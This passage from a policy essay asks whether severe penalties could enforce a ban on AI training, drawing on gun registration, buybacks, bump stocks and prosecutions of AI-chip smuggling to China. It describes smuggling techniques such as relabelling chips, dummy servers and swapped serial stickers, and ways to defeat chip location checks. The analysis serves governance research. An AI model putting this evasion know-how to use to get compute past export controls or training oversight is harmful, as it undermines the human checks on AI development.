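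Registering becomes the better choice if the owner can't use the rifle without doing so. Joel Cramer, a Connecticut gun dealer who thought the law pointless, registered anyway because an unregistered rifle could not leave his house and would be "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing". If hiding the rifle in the example cuts its value from $1,500 to $500, its owner is left with $300 after the expected penalty, compared with $1,200 if he registers. A man in Cohoes, New York, who had not registered told GBH that friends "out in the boondocks" had advised him not to bother. People who can shoot on their own land lose less by hiding a rifle. A graphics card loses no value when hidden, since it works as well in a locked room as anywhere else.

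Owners who miss the deadline have more reason not to register. Robert Bevis, a gun shop owner who was suing to overturn the Illinois ban, said that registering late would mean admitting to having an illegal weapon. NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024) reports that the state police kept the registration website open and said the law set no penalty for late submissions, but left enforcement to local police and prosecutors. By late January about 5,900 more people had registered. A clear amnesty might have brought in others. Better publicity might also have helped, because the website had opened only in October and Bevis thought some owners did not know that the law covered their shotguns and pistols.

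Other owners could change the gun instead of declaring it. Bevis sold bolts that turned an AR-15 into a legal rifle that the user must reload by hand, and an owner could easily swap the old part back if the courts struck down the ban. Connecticut banned more guns in 2023, partly because some models fitted none of its definitions of a pistol, rifle or shotgun, and then opened a second round of registration. Some owners responded despite the poor result of the first round. The Day's *Assault weapon deadline looming* describes them hurrying to a gun shop to register before May 2024.

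### Sheriffs who refuse to enforce a law

Dozens of Illinois sheriffs publicly said they would not enforce the ban. James Mendrick, the sheriff of DuPage County, later changed his mind after he faced censure and learned that the law would not require him to check on owners. Several county sheriffs in New York also opposed parts of the SAFE Act. Most American sheriffs are elected, so a governor usually can't dismiss one who refuses to enforce a gun law, and many of their voters own those guns.

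Suppose local police would punish 2% of unregistered owners in half the counties and nobody in the other half. The average chance of punishment is 1%, but no owner faces that chance. In the second group of counties, the expected penalty from local police is zero however severe a sentence the legislature sets, and the sheriffs there have announced that they won't punish anyone. State troopers can still make arrests in those counties, so the real chance of punishment is above zero, but it is so small that longer sentences deter very little.

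A national government has less control over local police than a state does. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local officers to carry out background checks on handgun buyers. Federal agents can enforce federal law themselves, as they did when New York stopped helping with Prohibition, but they are far fewer than local police. Alberta, Ontario and several other Canadian provinces have likewise resisted the federal programme for buying back banned rifles, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026).

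### What a payment adds to the threat

Return to the owner whose rifle is worth $1,500 to him and who faces a 1% chance of a $20,000 penalty. If the government orders him to surrender it for nothing, he compares $1,500 with an expected penalty of $200 and keeps it. Now let the government offer a payment, B. He hands in the rifle if

B + p × F > V

where V is what the rifle is worth to him. A payment of $1,400 brings the left side to $1,600, and he gives it up. To get the same result by punishment alone, the government would have to raise the chance of punishment from 1% to 8%, or the penalty from $20,000 to $160,000, which many owners could not pay.

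The owner is certain to receive the payment B, so it can persuade him even if he doubts that the police will find him. A payment also works on people who couldn't pay a fine, and juries and sheriffs have no opportunity to block it. But the government pays everyone who comes forward, including those who would have obeyed without payment. If 100,000 owners take the $1,400, the government pays $140 million. Owners who value the rifle at more than $1,600 still keep it, and they may include someone planning a murder.

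### Buybacks in Australia, New Zealand and Canada

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments soon agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to pay owners roughly the market price. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns over the following year or so, and the government paid them a little over A$300 million, or nearly A$500 a gun. The guns handed in are often put at a fifth of all privately owned guns, most of which remained legal. Nobody reliably knows what share of the banned guns owners handed in, because three states had not required people to register rifles and shotguns.

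New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Owners had until December to sell them to the police, and anyone who kept one after that faced up to five years in prison. By 13 February 2020 owners had handed in 61,332 firearms or had gunsmiths make them legal. The government had paid NZ$102 million by the deadline, about NZ$1,700 for each gun, although some of that was for magazines and parts. Running the scheme cost up to another NZ$35 million, nearly double the original estimate, according to American Rifleman's *New Zealand Gun Buyback Program Plagued By Failures* (2020).

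New Zealand police had estimated that there were between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). If the highest estimate was right, owners handed in about 26% of them. The lowest must be too low, because owners handed in more than 55,000. The country had licensed gun owners but kept no register of most rifles. The auditors declined to draw any conclusion about compliance in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*.

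Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since 2020 and set aside nearly C$250 million to buy an estimated 136,000 from individuals, or about C$1,800 each. A week before the deadline of 31 March, owners had declared more than 51,000 (Bronskill, 2026, *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*). The final number was over 68,000, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), so about a quarter of the declarations came in the last week or so. The total is half the number the government had budgeted for, but not necessarily half the number of banned firearms that individuals own.

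New South Wales opened another buyback on 2 November 2026, after two attackers killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach the previous December. The scheme pays up to A$1,000 a gun and enforces a new limit of four guns per person, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Australian states have registered rifles and shotguns as well as handguns since the 1996 reforms, so the police should know who is over the limit, which makes this buyback a better test of compliance than the earlier schemes. It is too early for results, and no other state had joined the national plan by late October, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026).

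### Bump stocks

A bump stock is an attachment that uses a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman in Las Vegas used them in 2017 to kill more than 50 people at a concert. In December 2018 the Trump administration classified bump stocks as machine guns, which gave owners until late March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in. The federal government paid no compensation. Anyone who kept one risked up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

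The government estimated that Americans had between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks, according to The Washington Times (2019). By 4 April owners had given up 582 to the federal firearms agency, according to Justice Department records cited in Gun Owners of America's *Bump stock ban’s flop a bad omen for Democrats’ gun buyback plan*. That is between 0.1% and 0.2% of the estimated total. The compliance rate could be higher because, as the department pointed out, owners could also destroy the devices at home or take them to local police. PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* reports that the largest seller surrendered its remaining inventory of about 60,000. A company with a known address and a large inventory has much more to fear than a private owner. The police chief of Toledo, Ohio, told The Blade (2019) that he had never heard of one of his officers finding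 a bump stock on a rifle.

Washington state offered $150 for each bump stock and received about 1,000 before the money ran out. If the state's share of the nation's bump stocks matched its share of the population, about 2.3%, it had between 6,400 and 12,000, and the payment brought in 8 to 16% of them. A larger budget would probably have brought in more. Some of the difference between Washington and the rest of the country may have other causes, since Washington had passed its own ban and owners elsewhere had no reason to report a device they had destroyed. But $150 appears to have persuaded more people to go to the police than the threat of ten years in prison did.

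In June 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on bump stocks 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill*, holding that a rifle fitted with one is not a machine gun under federal law. Owners who had hidden their bump stocks could now keep them openly wherever state law allowed, while those who had obeyed the ban had lost theirs for nothing. The case gives owners of other banned goods a reason to wait, since a court might make those goods legal again. The government therefore has to offer a higher payment or make a more credible threat to persuade them to hand the goods in.

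Canada's Supreme Court has agreed to hear a challenge to the country's 2020 gun ban, and the government has extended its amnesty for owners until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. The compensation programme is closing before then. It rewarded owners who signed up early, but the longer amnesty lets the others wait for the ruling without risking prosecution. If the ban survives, they will have to dispose of their guns without payment, Dhaliwal (2026) reports in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*

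### Compliance and harm

A law that most owners ignore can still reduce harm. Lawlor said that Connecticut wanted fewer of these weapons in circulation rather than a complete register, and that the number would fall over time because nobody could legally buy or sell them there. A law that most owners obey may also do little, since the people who register or surrender guns are probably the least likely to misuse them. The NSSF noted that killers in Connecticut had used a rifle in only one murder between 2004 and the Newtown shooting, so even full compliance could have done little to reduce ordinary homicide. But limits on sales might have hindered the mass shooters at Highland Park and Bondi, who had obtained their guns legally, even if thousands of other owners had hidden their rifles.

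The evidence on whether bans reduce harm is mixed. KUNC's *Disconnect Between Banning High-Capacity Magazines and Decreasing Deaths* reports that a study by Gius found no fall in mass shootings from state bans, while Michael Siegel of Boston University found fewer mass shootings in states that ban large magazines. Gius pointed out that people can buy a gun in a neighbouring state and bring it home. States that pass such laws differ from other states in many ways, and mass shootings are rare enough that a few events can change the result.

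Australia had 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before its 1996 gun reforms and none in the 20 years after. Simon Chapman and colleagues, who published this count in 2016, also found that gun deaths fell faster after the reforms. But killings and suicides by other means fell as well, so the researchers could not say how much of the decline the reforms caused. In a 2010 comparison of Australian states, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found that gun suicides fell most where the buyback had collected the most guns per person.

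## Smuggled AI chips

Smuggling AI chips is harder to hide than keeping a banned rifle at home, because a smuggler has to buy the chips from a dealer, ship them across borders and collect payment, and each step leaves records. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The penalties for exporting them without one are severe, but there are few inspectors and the chips are very valuable. These conditions make export controls the closest existing test of how a ban on AI training might fare.

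### The rules since January 2026

For most of that time the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, presumed that it would refuse a licence for China. Its new rule of 15 January 2026 replaced this with a case-by-case review for some chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The rule rates a chip by its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 this gives

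990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The ceiling for the milder treatment is a score of 21,000, with a second limit on memory speed. The H100 falls below the ceiling, as does the H200, a version with more memory. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it.

To get the milder treatment, an exporter must meet several conditions. Sales of the product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The Chinese buyer must use know-your-customer checks to identify its own customers and keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and four other countries, or owned by companies there.

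Scott Alexander, who defends similar rules for the AI 2040 plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten that the government imposed these conditions with hardly any public objection. He compares chip regulation to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He thinks chips are easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. The comparison works for manufacturers and large buyers, but not for smugglers, who don't apply for the export licences that carry these conditions.

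Smugglers rely on export rules that differ by country. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that exporters need no licence to send servers with AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore. If the buyer there has a Chinese parent company, the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses a licence by default, so enforcement depends on knowing who the buyer really is. Some chips may leak without false papers. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States obtained advanced Nvidia chips, then leased or sold some to firms in Southeast Asia (*Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

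### Penalties and inspectors

A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Smuggling carries up to ten years more. The Bureau can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum was about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the civil penalty for an illegal sale of $10 million could reach $20 million.

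When IAPS described the Bureau as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools, its entire budget was about $191 million. In CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, notes that a single shipment of high-end chips can cost more than the Bureau spends on enforcement in a year. In 2025 the Bureau had about a dozen officers abroad. According to another CNAS report, only one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which most known smuggling routes run.

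### How many chips get through

That CNAS report, which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published in June 2025, contains the best-known estimate of the trade. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody records smuggled goods, so they relied largely on press reports of particular deals and similar evidence. Their range is wide because so little is known about the trade.

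Figures from 2025 make the lower end of the 2024 estimates hard to believe. American prosecutors allege that one group diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At $35,000 to $50,000 a chip, that is 10,000 to 15,000 chips, as many as the lowest estimate for all of 2024. PC Gamer repeats a report that smugglers sent $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after the rules tightened in 2025, a period that includes most of those weeks. The true total was probably well above $1 billion, since prosecutors are unlikely to have found about half the trade.

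Smuggling accounts for only part of the hardware whose owner or location investigators can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company into 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by others, including smaller known companies. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Chips with a known owner may still have no known location, since Epoch has matched only 15% of all frontier AI chips to identified data centres. A chip bought by a front company in Malaysia could also count as traced while running in China.

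### Three prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, ran a company called Hao Global that prosecutors say had almost no assets. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips, worth at least $160 million. He told suppliers that his customers were in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. He received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China (Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

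In February 2025 investigators in Atlanta seized a shipment of circuit boards for these chips because its shipping information misdescribed the contents, according to CyberScoop. At a warehouse in New Jersey, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". One worker told investigators that instructions came through an encrypted group chat and that the pay was in cash. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The smuggling charge carried up to ten years in prison and the export charge up to five, but Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a lighter sentence, Covering Katy News reports. Prosecutors have also charged two other men, who are presumed innocent.

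In December 2025, on the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The new licensing rule followed five weeks later. Hsu's exports remained crimes because he had lied to evade the licence requirement. But a smuggler who sees the government legalize some of his goods may reasonably wonder how long the rest will stay illegal, much as owners of bump stocks could wait for a court to side with them.

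The second case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro: Wally Liaw, one of its founders, Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million of which then went to China. Super Micro faces no charge and says it is cooperating.

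In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. Sun had helped to set out non-working dummies in their place (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. An inspector comparing stickers with a list would have missed the swap, but the footage gave prosecutors evidence of it. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due in November, but the judge moved it to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer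 Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

The third case is so far only a set of allegations, based on bank records and emails. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over more than $300 million in servers. Prosecutors say he bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur, and that a partner then emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. They also say that two shipping firms in Malaysia paid Lui's company more than $176 million in 2024.

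Other countries are also investigating, which matters because much of the evidence is abroad. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chip (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its home affairs ministry has complained that Super Micro gave it limited help, which the company disputes (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

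### The chance of being caught

These cases allow a rough estimate of the chance that a smuggled chip leads to criminal charges. For 2024, take three-eighths of Hsu's 7,000 chips, since three of his eight months fell in that year, or about 2,600. At the $35,000 a chip that Lui allegedly paid, the $176 million his company received would cover about 5,000 more. Dividing the total by the median CNAS estimate gives

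7,600 ÷ 140,000 ≈ 5%

The share is 76% if smugglers moved only 10,000 chips that year and 2% if they moved 400,000. The 76% figure would mean that a small agency had uncovered most of a secret trade, so the truth probably lies nearer the other two. The estimate treats allegations as proven and leaves out smaller cases and any that are still secret. Prosecutors may also bring more charges over smuggling that took place in 2024, which would raise it.

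Authorities intercept far fewer smuggled chips than they later bring charges over. In the investigation that caught Hsu, they seized just over $50 million in chips and cash. If that is typical, perhaps one smuggled chip in a hundred fails to reach its buyer.

A smuggler who keeps going faces a much higher risk than these percentages suggest. Prosecutors accuse ALX Solutions, a small California company, of sending at least 20 shipments before December 2024, when it allegedly mislabelled a load of restricted chips. If each shipment has a 5% chance of leading to charges, the chance of getting through 20 is

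0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So nearly two in three such smugglers would face charges by the end. The payments could expose them even if customs officers never opened a box. The Justice Department says that companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX, and that the firms listed as its customers did not.

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

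### What the black-market price says about risk

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, and part of the difference compensates smugglers for the risk of punishment, just as part of the price of cocaine compensates drug dealers. The mark-up is therefore a second way to estimate the chance of punishment, at least as smugglers perceive it.

Suppose a smuggler spends C on buying and moving the goods and can sell them for S. With probability p the authorities seize the shipment and punish him, which costs him F on top of the goods. He breaks even when

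(1 − p) × S = C + p × F

which gives

p = (S − C) ÷ (S + F)

Above that value of p, smuggling loses money on average. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight B200 chips for about 50% more than similar servers cost in the United States. The same mark-up on Lui's purchase price of about $280,000 a server makes S $420,000. If shipping and middlemen cost $30,000 a server, C is $310,000. The table assumes that the smuggler would pay $500,000 to avoid each year in prison, and shows the chance of punishment above which he should give up.

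| Size of shipment | Sentence of 1 year | Sentence of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 server | 12% | 1% |
| 27 servers | 25% | 14% |

A long prison sentence strongly deters someone from smuggling one server but is a much weaker deterrent to smuggling 27, because the profit grows with the shipment and the sentence hardly does. At a 5% chance of punishment, the only smuggler in the table who should give up is the one facing 20 years for a single server. Civil penalties of up to twice the transaction's value do grow with the shipment, but a shell company like Hao Global can't pay them.

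If anyone could enter the trade, competition would push the mark-up down until it just covered costs and risk. A 50% mark-up on a large shipment would then mean that smugglers who expected a year in prison put the chance of punishment at about 25%, five times the estimate from the court cases. They may overestimate the risk or dislike it more than the formula allows. In practice, few people can get thousands of restricted chips from a supplier, and those who can may charge for their connections, so 25% is better read as an upper limit.

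Other factors also hold down the price of smuggled chips. Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products, according to a spokesman cited in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, so a smuggled chip is worth less to its buyer. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. The *Hindustan Times* describes data centres in Malaysia that firms such as Alibaba could use remotely. The mark-up can therefore be low even when the risk to smugglers is high, if few of them find the business worthwhile.

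### Gaming cards

The controls treat consumer graphics cards much more leniently. High-end cards need a licence for China, but the Bureau may grant them a special exception because their makers do not design or market them for data centres. IAPS studied whether Chinese organizations could use the exception to accumulate a lot of computing power. The study predates OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so its forecasts about particular models are out of date, but its account of the loophole remains useful.

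A high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip, and IAPS estimated that data-centre chips trained large models about three times as fast. A buyer could therefore get more than three times as much training for the same money from gaming cards, not counting the extra machines, electricity and engineering. Chinese workshops were already adding memory to some cards or reshaping them to fit into servers, and resellers were reportedly hoarding the cards.

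IAPS simulated three buying programmes up to 2035. In the first, buyers import cards legally but slowly enough to avoid provoking tighter rules. In the second, they spend heavily and keep broad market access, which IAPS considered implausible because the Bureau would notice and respond. In the third, stricter enforcement forces them to smuggle some of the cards. A well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years, and better enforcement would cut that to about a third. The cards' total computing power would be at most a fifth of what IAPS expected from China's own AI chips, so buyers would have little reason to stockpile them if domestic production went well.

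IAPS still advised the Bureau to keep the distinction between gaming cards and data-centre chips for the time being, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get round by adjusting a product to fall just under the limit. It recommended refusing the exception to blacklisted companies and to any future card that proves very good at training large models. Nvidia's licence terms already forbid using gaming cards in data centres. IAPS suggested that manufacturers also cancel the warranty of cards used that way in restricted countries, though this is a light penalty for a buyer who plans to take the card apart.

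### Location checks and rewards

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require restricted chips to carry a means of checking their location. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The reply could arrive in three milliseconds. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least

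2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds

A network delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method would have exposed the dummy servers at once, since a dummy contains no chip to reply. But it fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, and a chip kept offline can't answer. Inspectors could at least start with the chips that don't answer. Chips that can't run the check would also stay in use for years, as the FCC expected of old CB sets when it considered requiring radios to identify themselves.

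Nvidia objected to building controls into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and hidden access would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Customers in China had similar worries, and the Chinese internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. These objections apply more to remote shutdown than to a location check, which need not give anyone control of the chip. Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could check a chip's location, but it was optional, and a customer who intended to smuggle the chips would presumably not install it.

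The company also disputes that smuggling works well enough to justify new controls. After Lui's arrest, it called smuggling a "losing proposition", saying that smugglers face legal, economic and technical obstacles, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The mark-up on smuggled servers suggests that many people in the trade consider it profitable.

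Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. Congress passed neither bill that year. The maximum civil penalty for a $7.6 million sale would be twice its value, or $15.2 million, and an informant would receive $1.5 million to $4.6 million of that. Warehouse workers paid in cash to change labels would have a strong reason to report the scheme. But the reward depends on the fines the government collects, so someone who reports a shell company with an empty bank account might get little or nothing.

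Both measures would raise the chance of punishment without lengthening sentences. The government has found other ways to do this. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers they thought were at high risk of diversion.

### Where the comparison stops

Export controls are meant to slow a rival country down, so they can succeed even if many chips get through. If smugglers delivered 140,000 chips to China in 2024, that is a modest number compared with the millions that the largest American companies own. But it would be enough for 8,750 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities.

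A smuggler wants money, and the threat of losing it can deter him. To make a profit he also has to sell in volume, which requires suppliers, customers, warehouse workers and shipping firms, any of whom can give him away. Someone who wants to train a model out of curiosity, for status or for a cause may not weigh the penalty against a profit. He might need only two servers, which one person can legally buy in the United States today and never has to send through customs. If he uses gaming cards he already owns, there is no new purchase for an investigator to notice.

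The authorities also get many chances to catch a smuggler, because he repeats the offence, whereas a person who trains one model and stops gives them only one run to detect. But American courts cannot reach a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips, so American penalties fall on the middlemen, who can pass the cost on to the company. Under a treaty signed by China, Chinese police could punish the buyers too.

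## Whether severe penalties could replace monitoring of AI training

A chip smuggler wants money, so a large enough expected penalty can make him stop. A ban on training would also have to deter people with other motives, and some with almost nothing to lose. An offence stops paying when p × F exceeds the gain G, so the chance of punishment must be greater than

G ÷ F

This assumes that the offender keeps the gain, as he would if the police arrested him after he had finished and used the model. If they stop him before he finishes, he loses the gain too. He then weighs (1 − p) × G against p × F, and p only has to exceed

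G ÷ (G + F)

The two formulas give very different answers for a company, a small laboratory, a lone researcher and a government. The sums of money and prison terms in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

### Four kinds of offender

Suppose a forbidden model would bring an established AI company $20 billion in profit. The company is worth $500 billion, and a conviction would cost it half its value in fines, lost licences and lost customers. An 8% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. The real chance would probably be much higher, because inspectors know where its data centres are and thousands of employees would have to keep quiet.

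Severe penalties on a company can't replace monitoring if the company expects a forbidden model to lead to superintelligence. If its managers think that is worth $1 trillion, more than everything the company could lose, even certain punishment wouldn't deter it. A company close to bankruptcy also has little to lose by training the model. Governments can threaten the managers themselves with prison, which gives them a reason to refuse even when the shareholders would gain.

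Suppose the three founders of a laboratory with 30 employees expect to sell a forbidden model for $20 million. They could lose the laboratory's $10 million in assets, and each would pay $5 million to avoid the prison sentence, so F is $25 million. To deter them, the authorities need an 80% chance of punishing them after the sale or a 44% chance of catching them before it. A larger fine wouldn't lower the chances the authorities need, because the founders couldn't pay it.

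A researcher may train a banned model out of conviction rather than for money, believing that it will cure diseases or that no government has the right to forbid it. If he would accept life in prison for finishing the model, no sentence will deter him. Suppose instead that he would accept ten years and the law threatens him with twenty. If he discounts future years by 10% a year, twenty years weigh only about a third more than ten. To deter him, the authorities then need a 74% chance of punishing him after he finishes, or a 43% chance of stopping and punishing him before. If he works with a few H100s in a rented room, their chance of doing either is far lower.

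Governments can't be jailed, so other countries have to use sanctions or force. Suppose a government values a powerful model at $2 trillion, and sanctions would cost it $300 billion a year for five years. The total of $1.5 trillion is less than the model's value, so sanctions alone wouldn't deter it. MIRI's technical governance team cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and came under crippling sanctions from most of the world. The team would therefore have the coalition escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware, which could deprive the government of the model.

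| Offender | Gain (G) | Possible loss (F) | Chance needed if punishment comes afterwards | Chance needed if the authorities stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $20 billion | $250 billion | 8% | 7% |
| Small laboratory | $20 million | $25 million | 80% | 44% |
| Researcher acting from conviction | Worth 10 years in prison | 20 years in prison | 74% | 43% |
| State-backed project | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | Even certainty is not enough | 57% |

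On these figures, the company is the easiest to watch and to deter. Only a high chance of punishment would deter the researcher or the government, and they are also best able to avoid detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which suggests how much hardware a determined government might gather without permission.

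A government can also shield its staff from foreign police, and someone asked to work on a secret project may fear refusing his own government more than he fears arrest abroad. MIRI's proposed agreement is meant to change researchers' incentives directly. Those who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest, former AI developers could get paid positions in safer research, and people who exposed a secret project could claim asylum. Any country that left the agreement would have to help neutralize its chip clusters over twelve months.

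### Fines in present AI laws

The penalties in existing AI laws are much smaller. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

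These laws require large developers to, for example, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of them bans training. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. That is less than a tenth of the company's $20 billion gain in the example, so the fine couldn't deter a forbidden training run even if punishment were certain.

But the fines may be large enough for the duties they enforce. Publishing a safety plan costs a large company little, and anyone can see whether it has done so, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. Incidents are easier to hide, though California protects employees who report certain dangers. A ban on training would need far heavier penalties, which the MIRI draft leaves to each government. The draft requires only that a government "prohibits and prevents" restricted research, which Scher thinks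 could plausibly mean prison sentences.

### When one success may be too many

In Becker's model, the government tolerates some offences because preventing the last few costs more than the harm they do. Suppose 100 people would train a forbidden model if nothing stopped them, and the penalty deters 99% of them. That would be an excellent result for most crimes, but it may not be enough if the one person who still tries could cause a catastrophe by succeeding.

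The share of people a penalty must deter rises quickly with the number willing to break the ban. If 300 people are willing, a government that wants less than a 1% chance of even one banned training run succeeding has to deter 99.997% of them. If inspectors also stop 99% of attempts, deterring 99.7% is enough. California's threat of decades in prison for a third serious offence cut arrests by 17 to 20%, so a penalty that deterred all but a handful of determined people would have to be far more effective.

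The danger is smaller if most forbidden models would do no harm. If one completed run in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, some governments might accept a few violations a year, especially if the ban gave researchers more time to work on safety. The MIRI limit is also set below the level that its drafters consider dangerous. The amount of deterrence a ban needs therefore depends on the probability that a single run leads to disaster, which nobody knows how to measure.

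In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Most people would never use one, but a few would, out of hatred, ideology or madness, whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

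He argues that a civilization in this position would need effective global government and policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software checking the feeds for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant, and he treats the argument as one reason for building it, to be weighed against other considerations.

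Many people who train forbidden models would want to help humanity or make money, and would not believe the warnings. That makes them more numerous than Bostrom's residual, the people who want to destroy civilization, but also easier to deter or persuade.

Becker's method can still handle a very large harm, but it gives a different answer. Suppose monitoring costs $10 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It then prevents an average of $100 billion in harm a year, ten times its cost. A government that accepts these figures should punish severely and also spend heavily on detection, because cutting detection to almost nothing would lose more than it saved. Critics can reply that such arithmetic justifies almost any measure if the assumed catastrophe is large enough. They can also object that the $10 billion leaves out the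 value of the liberties that monitoring takes away.

Shorter training runs are also harder to stop before they finish. A site with 100 H100s would need up to eight months for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding the site in any month, they stop an eight-month run 57% of the time. Better training methods could cut the necessary computation a hundredfold in a little over four years, which would shorten the run to two and a half days. At the same monthly detection rate, the chance of finding the site before the run finished would fall below 1%. Investigators might still find it later and punish the owner, but he could already have copied the weights to other countries.

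### Damages for near misses

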